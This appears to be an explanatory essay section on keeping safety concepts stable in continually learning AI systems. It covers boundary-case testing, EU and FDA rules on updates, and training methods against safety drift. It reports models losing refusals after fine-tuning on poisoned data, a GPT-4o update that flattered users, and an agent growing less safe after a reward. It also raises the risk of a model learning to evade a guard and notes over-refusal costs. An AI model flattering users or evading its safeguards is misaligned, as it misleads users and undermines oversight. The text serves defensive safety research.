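To find out whether a robot still recognises a man under a blanket, the maker needs test cases close to the boundary of each concept, because measuring seven general traits won't show this. A good way to build these cases is in pairs that look alike but call for different actions.

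| Concept | The robot should protect someone | The robot should carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Brian is asleep under a blanket | The same blanket covers a pile of cushions |
| Person | Brenda is sitting in her wheelchair | The wheelchair is empty, with a coat over its back |
| Person | A child is lying on the carpet | A child-sized doll is lying in the same place |
| Harm | Someone asks it to unplug Brian's oxygen machine to free a socket | Someone asks it to unplug a lamp to free a socket |
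| Harm | Someone asks it to move a chair that Brian is leaning on | Someone asks it to move the same chair when nobody is near |
| Harm | Someone asks for a dose of medicine that would kill without raising suspicion | Someone asks for the highest safe dose |

The robot passes a pair only if it gets both cases right. An error in the first column is a missed case, and an error in the second is an over-extension of the concept. A robot that stopped for everything would have no missed cases but would fail every pair.

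The maker should count the two kinds of error separately. Suppose the test set has 200 pairs, and an update makes the robot miss 12 covered people it used to recognise but stops it from mistaking 12 piles of cushions for people. Its total score is unchanged, but it has become more dangerous. If the update had no real effect on covered people, gains and losses would be equally likely, and the chance of 12 losses and no gains would be about 1 in 4,000. The maker should therefore compare results case by case, as Harmon and colleagues did for forgotten facts.

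A graded series would help too, such as photographs of a sleeping person under one, two and three blankets. The robot should also act on the cases in a simulator, with the same reasoning settings it uses in people's homes.

The maker can also check that the robot's behaviour stays the same when something irrelevant changes, which engineers call metamorphic testing. Chan gives the example of a self-driving car, which should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030. For the robot, the maker could vary the colour of the blanket or the person's skin colour and check that this doesn't affect whether the robot stops. The test works even when people disagree about the right answer, because it only checks for consistency. But a robot that ignored everybody would also be consistent, so the test can't replace the pairs. Chan notes that researchers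 haven't yet applied the method to continual learning and that it probably won't be enough by itself.

Disputed cases, such as the embryos in the fertility clinic, belong in a separate, unscored list. If an update changes how a system treats them, the developer should refer the change to whoever has the authority to accept or reject it.

### Testing where learning could lead

These tests show how a model has changed so far. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose also studying its trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it learns. Before release, a developer would let copies of the system learn over many sessions in a sandbox, a controlled environment. Their experiences would come from scripts, simulated users who react to what the system does, and the system's own choices. The developer would pause learning at regular intervals to test each copy, then let it continue. Pausing keeps the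 copies from learning from the tests.

The robot's maker could run 100 copies, each in a different simulated home, for thirty simulated weeks. If one copy stopped yielding to people, the maker could look for the experiences that caused it. If all 100 kept yielding, the maker could be 95% confident only that the true failure rate was below about 3%. With robots in 50,000 homes, that could still mean up to about 1,500 dangerous ones. Even this limit assumes that the simulated homes resemble real ones.

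Developers could also use the sandbox runs to train a monitor that forecasts behaviour. It would learn from records of a system's state, the experiences that followed and its later test results. After release, it might flag a home where complaints about unnecessary stops were likely to make the robot less careful. The paper cites a study by Bigelow and colleagues that predicted how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context, but forecasting the effects of months of learning would be much harder.

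Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons why it might be impossible to predict from tests how a learning system will behave. Tiny differences in experience could grow until two nearly identical systems behave quite differently, as small disturbances do in the weather. A learning system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors, and settle into one depending on its early experiences. A hundred simulated robots could all settle into a safe pattern while a rare series of events in a real home led to a dangerous one. Testers could therefore not rule out a dangerous pattern however many safe runs they saw, although a single dangerous run would prove that one exists.

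The paper is a proposal without experiments, so we don't yet know how common these problems are. A single experience may matter a great deal. In the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues, an agent became much less safe soon after it received a high rating for an unreasonable refund. The paper recommends testing today's systems first, especially those that learn through context and stored memories.

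### What the law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but it doesn't require a new test after every update. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants or many kinds of AI in medical devices, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification," which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

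For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act also requires the provider to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

How much protection this gives depends on the limit the plan sets. If a provider promised only to keep each version within one percentage point of the previous one, the drift from 2% to 6% would be allowed. The same drift would exceed a limit of one point above the original rate after about five updates, though the provider would need far more than 500 prompts to enforce that limit reliably.

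Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment didn't change the rule on new assessments, but that rule has little practical effect until the others apply. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after release.

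Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether gradual learning would count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

The amendment also moved machinery to a list of products that most of the Act doesn't directly cover. If the household robot counts as machinery, its maker will mainly have to follow the EU's separate machinery rules. The duty to repeat the assessment wouldn't normally apply to an ordinary chatbot either, because it usually isn't a high-risk system.

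It can also be hard to say who is responsible for a change. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a developer that has prevented its model from discriminating by race. An insurance software company adapts the model, and an insurance agent then, through everyday use, unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to detect it. Under the AI Act, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to share documentation, known failures and access for testing, with some exceptions. But it is doubtful whether the agent's everyday use counts as modifying the system.

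The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since the end of 2022, federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A company could, for example, plan to retrain a program that reads X-rays on new images and release each version only if it passed a specified test. Once the FDA approved the plan, the company could make those updates without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The plan is optional, and a company can instead seek approval for each such change separately.

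The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests going further, by logging what a system has learned and requiring new tests once it has moved a set distance from the tested version. The choice of how to measure that distance would be crucial, because in experiments by Lu and colleagues, models became much more harmful while the total change in their weights or activations hardly grew. A limit on total change could therefore miss a dangerous update. Counting the cases a model misses in a fixed set of boundary tests, and setting the limit on that number, would track the danger more directly.

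## Training methods and limits that keep safety concepts stable

Tests can show that an update has damaged a concept, but developers also need ways to prevent the damage. Most methods hold something about the model fixed, such as its important weights, internal features or answers to stored requests, while it learns a new task. Others filter the training data or put limits around the finished model. None can protect a concept that the developer left out of the measurements or examples the method relies on.

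### Making important weights harder to change

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. *F*ᵢ is the weight's importance, or Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's answers to old examples would change if that weight moved. Developers can estimate it by averaging squared gradients over those examples. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

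In the two-weight person-detector, ordinary training on a coat stand lowered the standing person's score from 1 to 0.5. A weight's importance here is the average square of its input. A standing person has the input (1, 0), so the first weight has importance 1 and the second has importance 0. The penalty holds the first weight in place and lets the second fall to −1, so the person still scores 1 and the coat stand scores 0. If the penalty held both weights equally strongly, with λ = 4, the person would score 0.83 and the coat stand 0.67, and the detector would still mistake the coat stand for a person.

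Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read digits, shuffling the pixels in a different way for each task. When they penalized changes to all of the network's weights equally, it retained the first task but couldn't learn the next one properly. A penalty that was stronger for weights more important to earlier tasks let the network learn many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors.

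The method works less well in large language models. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on eight tasks in turn. With λ at 100, the model kept about 90% of its score on each task. Raising λ to 10,000 increased this to 99% but lowered the average score on newly learned tasks from 0.58 to 0.41. One likely reason is that each neuron contributes to many concepts. The researchers estimate that protecting the neurons important to one task restricted other tasks' features 91% to 96% as much as that task's own features. The method also required 6.5 gigabytes of storage per task.

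A second weakness is that a weight's measured importance depends on the old examples used to measure it. If the household robot's maker used recordings in which nobody was under a blanket, weights that matter only for recognising Brian under one would get almost no protection.

### Holding the model's answers in place

Replay and distillation protect behaviour on stored examples and leave the weights free to move. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combined them in one formula:

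$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X), Y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r\big)$$

*X* and *Y* are the new task's inputs and answers, and *X*ᵣ and *Y*ᵣ are the stored requests and their answers. *Z*ᵣ contains the original model's scores for each possible next word of those stored answers. CE (cross-entropy) penalises the model being trained for giving the right word a low probability, and MSE is the average squared difference between its scores and the original model's. Setting α to zero gives replay alone, and setting β to zero gives distillation alone.

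Suppose the original model refuses a certain harmful request 40% of the time. If the developer stores that request with a refusal, replay will push the refusal rate towards 100%, while distillation will pull it back towards 40%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored only harmful requests that the original model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. Distillation was therefore preserving good behaviour on every stored example, yet Mistral still complied with nearly half of the test requests. Preserving its existing refusals did not teach it to refuse requests it had always got wrong. Replay did, but it also caused much more over-refusal.

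Two related methods change what the developer must store or when the protection acts. Learning without Forgetting stores no old examples. It runs the new training data through both models and penalises differences between their last internal states. A-GEM keeps stored safety examples but uses them only to check each training step. If *g* is the gradient for the new task and *s* the gradient for the safety examples, it makes this correction whenever *g*·*s* is negative:

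$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\,s$$

For example, if *g* is (2, −1) and *s* is (0, 1), following *g* would worsen performance on the safety examples. The correction changes *g* to (2, 0), which leaves that performance unchanged to a first approximation.

### Seven kinds of training compared

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared these families. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that resembled them. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code. In a second set of runs, one fine-tuning example in ten was a harmful request with a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, averaged over three sets of requests.

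| Method | Harmless data: maths | Reviews | Code | Poisoned data: maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| Merging the safety-trained and fine-tuned weights | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | – | – | – |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
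| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Replay with an unlearning step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| Distillation on stored requests | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Methods that used stored safety examples did best on harmless data. Elastic weight consolidation did worst on mathematics, and on code it cut the model's score from 20.7% to 8.5%. Distillation on stored requests lowered scores by at most 2.8 points on any of the harmless tasks. It also needed few examples. With poisoned mathematics data, the harmful-compliance rate was 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50.

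The results for Learning without Forgetting need more caution because its compliance rates are identical for harmless and poisoned data on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error. It also failed to keep compliance low when the share of harmful examples in the mathematics data rose to 20%. The compliance rate was 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for distillation on stored requests. But after training on the data with 10% harmful examples, the model refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked dangerous when distillation was used, compared with 1% to 3% for Learning without Forgetting.

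Tests on the other two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, covered only three protective methods and one subject, mathematics. Distillation held harmful compliance to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and 4.0% for Gemma-2B, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Mistral's 7.1% is far lower than the 46.7% that remained after distillation in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study, and different starting points probably explain much of the gap. Alssum and colleagues had just trained their Mistral to refuse harmful requests, whereas the other Mistral complied with more than half of them before any update. Alssum and colleagues also tested only one update after the safety training, so their results don't show how well any of these methods would work over a series of updates.

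### Keeping updates out of safety-related directions

SafeAnchor, the method of Guo and colleagues, was built for a series of updates. It looks for the few directions in an adapter's weights that matter most for safe answers and keeps the new training from moving along them. For each new subject, it works as follows:

1. **Find the directions.** The developer runs 500 safety examples through the model and computes the Fisher information for each adapter layer as a full matrix, which also shows which combinations of weights matter. The directions that account for 90% of it form the safety subspace. On average there were about eight, in a space that has 131,072 dimensions for some layers.
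2. **Train around them.** If the columns of *V* are these directions, the method replaces each gradient *g* with *g* − *VV*ᵀ*g*, which removes the part inside the subspace. It relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's answers on the safety examples.
3. **Test and repair.** After each subject, the developer gives the model 200 other harmful requests. If its refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the original rate, it gets 200 steps of training on a mixture of safety examples and the current subject.
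4. **Update the directions.** The developer recomputes the safety subspace on the new model and merges it with the old one.

The table shows Llama-2-7B's safety score, the average of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, after each of five subjects.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
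| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| Removing gradients that conflict with safety | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After the first three subjects, SafeAnchor averaged 61.4 on the trained tasks, compared with 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, and took about 1.3 times as long. Most of the safety benefit came from avoiding changes along the safety directions during training, which by itself raised the safety score after three subjects from about 44 to 82. The order of the subjects hardly affected the final score.

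SafeAnchor slows the loss but doesn't stop it. The score fell by about two points per subject, and at that rate thirty weekly updates would lower it to about 33. The penalty on changed answers may contribute to the loss, because it compares each new model with the previous version rather than the original, so small changes can add up. A long series of updates could also use up the directions still free for learning, although the researchers saw no sign of this after five subjects.

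The safety score also doesn't count over-refusal, and the comparison with simple replay may be unfair. Mixing in 10% safety examples did poorly in this paper, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cut Mistral's harmful compliance to 1% with a similar share. The repair figures are also hard to reconcile. Any run below the paper's threshold of 86.8 should have triggered a repair, and repaired runs ended near 89, yet the average after code was 85.2. The threshold and the average may refer to different measures.

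SafeLoRA, which edits an update only after training, seems to work less well. In poisoned-data tests by Alssum and colleagues, it left harmful compliance between 24.4% and 72.4%.

### Leaving out the most damaging examples

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* takes a different approach and filters the new training data, so the developer needs no safety examples. The filter uses the size of an example's gradient:

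$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \theta) \rVert$$

A large *G*ᵢ means the model would have to change a lot to give the target answer. For each batch, the method first drops examples whose error is unusually high or low, which leaves about 68% of the batch. It then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median.

The examples with the largest gradients looked harmless. In a sample of 10,000 from the Dolly collection, their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, against 54.6 for examples with moderate gradients. Many were classification tasks or questions with a short factual answer. A chat model normally answers at length, so training it to reply with a word or two requires a large change. The researchers suggest that such changes partly undo the model's safety training. Consistent with this, models trained on these examples moved closer to their versions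 from before chat training.

The next table shows harmful compliance, in percent, averaged over the stages of a four-task sequence.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Moderate gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Selecting examples at random helped much less, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on fewer examples. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safest, but it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the new tasks than choosing those with moderate gradients. Limiting the size of each gradient while keeping all the examples barely helped. Qwen2.5's rate was still 31.2%, so the choice of examples matters more than the size of the training steps.

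The filter needs 51% more computation and reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. It could also be hard to use on a task with mostly short answers, because most of the examples available to select would have the damaging format.

### Protecting internal features

Ning and colleagues hold a model's features in place instead of its weights. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature. It turns each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and ideally each number represents one recognisable feature. For Gemma-2-9B, it turned 3,584 activations into 16,384 features at each of three layers. The autoencoder stays frozen while the model learns, so it measures the features the same way throughout training.

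The drift of feature *i* is the average change in its value over the words of a set of texts:

$$d_i = \operatorname{average}\,\big|f_i^{\text{now}} - f_i^{\text{reference}}\big|$$

The method adds two penalties to the error on the new task:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i p_i\,\max(0,\, d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \max(0,\, \varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2$$

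*N* is the number of features, and *m*ᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the new task uses feature *i*. In the version that stores no old data, *p*ᵢ is 1 − *m*ᵢ. The first penalty applies when a feature the task doesn't use drifts by more than εₛ. The second applies when a feature the task uses moves too little, so the model can't avoid forgetting by learning nothing. Another version stores activations from 200 old texts per task and keeps every feature steady on those texts.

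After eight tasks, Gemma's average score was 0.379 without protection, 0.524 with elastic weight consolidation, 0.539 with the feature method when it stored no old data, and 0.559 when it did. The difference between elastic weight consolidation and the feature method without old data could be due to chance, but the feature method stored only 197 kilobytes per task. The methods ranked in the same order on Llama-3.1-8B, with smaller differences.

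These experiments tested only whether the models kept skills such as summarising and arithmetic. They included no harmful requests and no safety features. The closest method with safety results is RefusalGuard, which holds activations steady along refusal directions.

The version without old data could even be risky for the household robot. A week of laundry recordings would strongly activate the features for cloth over a rounded shape. The method would treat those features as relevant to the task and push them to change, although the robot also uses them to recognise Brian under his blanket. The version with stored examples would be safer if the maker had stored pictures of covered people.

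### Limits outside training

Whatever the training method, a developer can also limit what an update can do. One option is to freeze the core model and confine learning to adapters or text. Tests have shown that this doesn't prevent harm by itself. Most of the fine-tuning experiments above trained adapters, and agents with frozen weights became less safe through their memories. But it does let a developer remove the new part, which is easiest with the latest adapter. In a series, each adapter learns on top of the ones before it, so removing the third of ten would leave the last seven on a different model from the one they were trained on.

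Limiting how far a model's weights can move from the tested version is mostly a proposal. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes work by Peng and colleagues in which small random changes to the weights hardly affected safety, while larger ones made it collapse abruptly. This seems to support a limit, but training doesn't change weights at random, and Lu and colleagues found that small changes can lead to harmful behaviour.

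Safety researchers have also suggested capping how far an updated model's answers can diverge from the tested model's. The updated model would write until its word choices had diverged by a set total, and then the tested model would take over. The cap would have to be very tight. Suppose the tested model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time and the updated model does so only 5% of the time. That reversal is a KL divergence of only 3.8 bits, so a cap of 10 bits per answer would allow it.

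Rollback has worked in practice. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of an update that made the model flatter users, but users had noticed that problem almost at once. If the robot's maker detected a slow drift only after eleven weekly updates, restoring the original model would discard eleven weeks of useful learning, and restoring the previous week's version would remove almost none of the drift.

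Some experiments support renewing safety training regularly. In SafeAnchor, 200 steps of repair took about five minutes and raised the safety score by 2.7 points on average. In tests on two runs, 800 steps added only another 0.3 points and lowered the score on the trained tasks by more than a point. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite a study by Ung and colleagues in which models ended up less safe when task training came after safety training than when it came before. A developer should therefore renew the safety training after each update, then test for over-refusal before release.

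The last option is a safeguard that isn't updated, such as a separate model that reads each request and answer and blocks harmful ones. Because it reads text rather than activations, changes inside the main model can't make it outdated the way they can with a probe. The studies above used such classifiers only to judge answers afterwards, and didn't test whether one could protect users through a long series of updates.

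A guard would reduce the number of harmful answers without stopping the drift. If it caught 90% of them and the model's harmful compliance rose from 2% to 6%, the share getting through would still triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The guard could catch fewer than 90% if the updated model produced new kinds of harmful answers. For the robot, the equivalent might be a simple force sensor that stops the arm on contact, whether or not the learned model recognises Brian. The maker should keep the guard's decisions out of the training rewards, or the model could learn to get past it.

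### Keeping errors along with the concepts

The main objection to these methods is that they also preserve the original model's mistakes, as distillation did with Mistral. Stronger protection makes a flawed concept harder to correct.

The two-weight detector shows how this happens. The original detector wrongly gave coat stands a score of 1, the same as people. If the maker had measured importance on both, the penalty would also pull the second weight back toward its old value. With λ = 4, training on the correct answer would lower the coat stand's score only to 0.57, so the detector would still treat it as a person.

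Other methods could block corrections for similar reasons. If the robot confidently classifies Brian under his blanket as a pile of laundry, training on the right answer will produce a large error and gradient, so gradient-based selection would probably discard the example. SafeAnchor removes changes along the directions that matter most for safe answers, but correcting a safety concept may require changes along those same directions. These are inferences from how the methods work, since none of the studies tried to correct a protected concept.

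The objection is a good reason not to protect everything, but it doesn't justify leaving concepts unprotected. With replay, a developer can correct a model and protect it in the same training, although the correction went too far with Mistral. Replay allows both because the stored answers don't have to come from the original model.

A more precise version would train differently on different stored examples. The developer would use distillation to preserve the original model's correct answers and replay to teach corrected ones, pairing each correction with a similar harmless case to limit over-refusal. The developer would set aside disputed cases, such as the clinic's embryos, until a legitimate revision. The combined formula allows this if α and β can vary by example, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same values for every stored example.

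The developer must also decide when to change the reference model. If every weekly release becomes the new reference, small errors can build up, as they may have done in SafeAnchor. If the reference never changes, each update will work against earlier corrections. The developer should therefore change the reference only after a deliberate correction has passed tests against the old reference, including tests on the boundary cases that the correction wasn't meant to affect.
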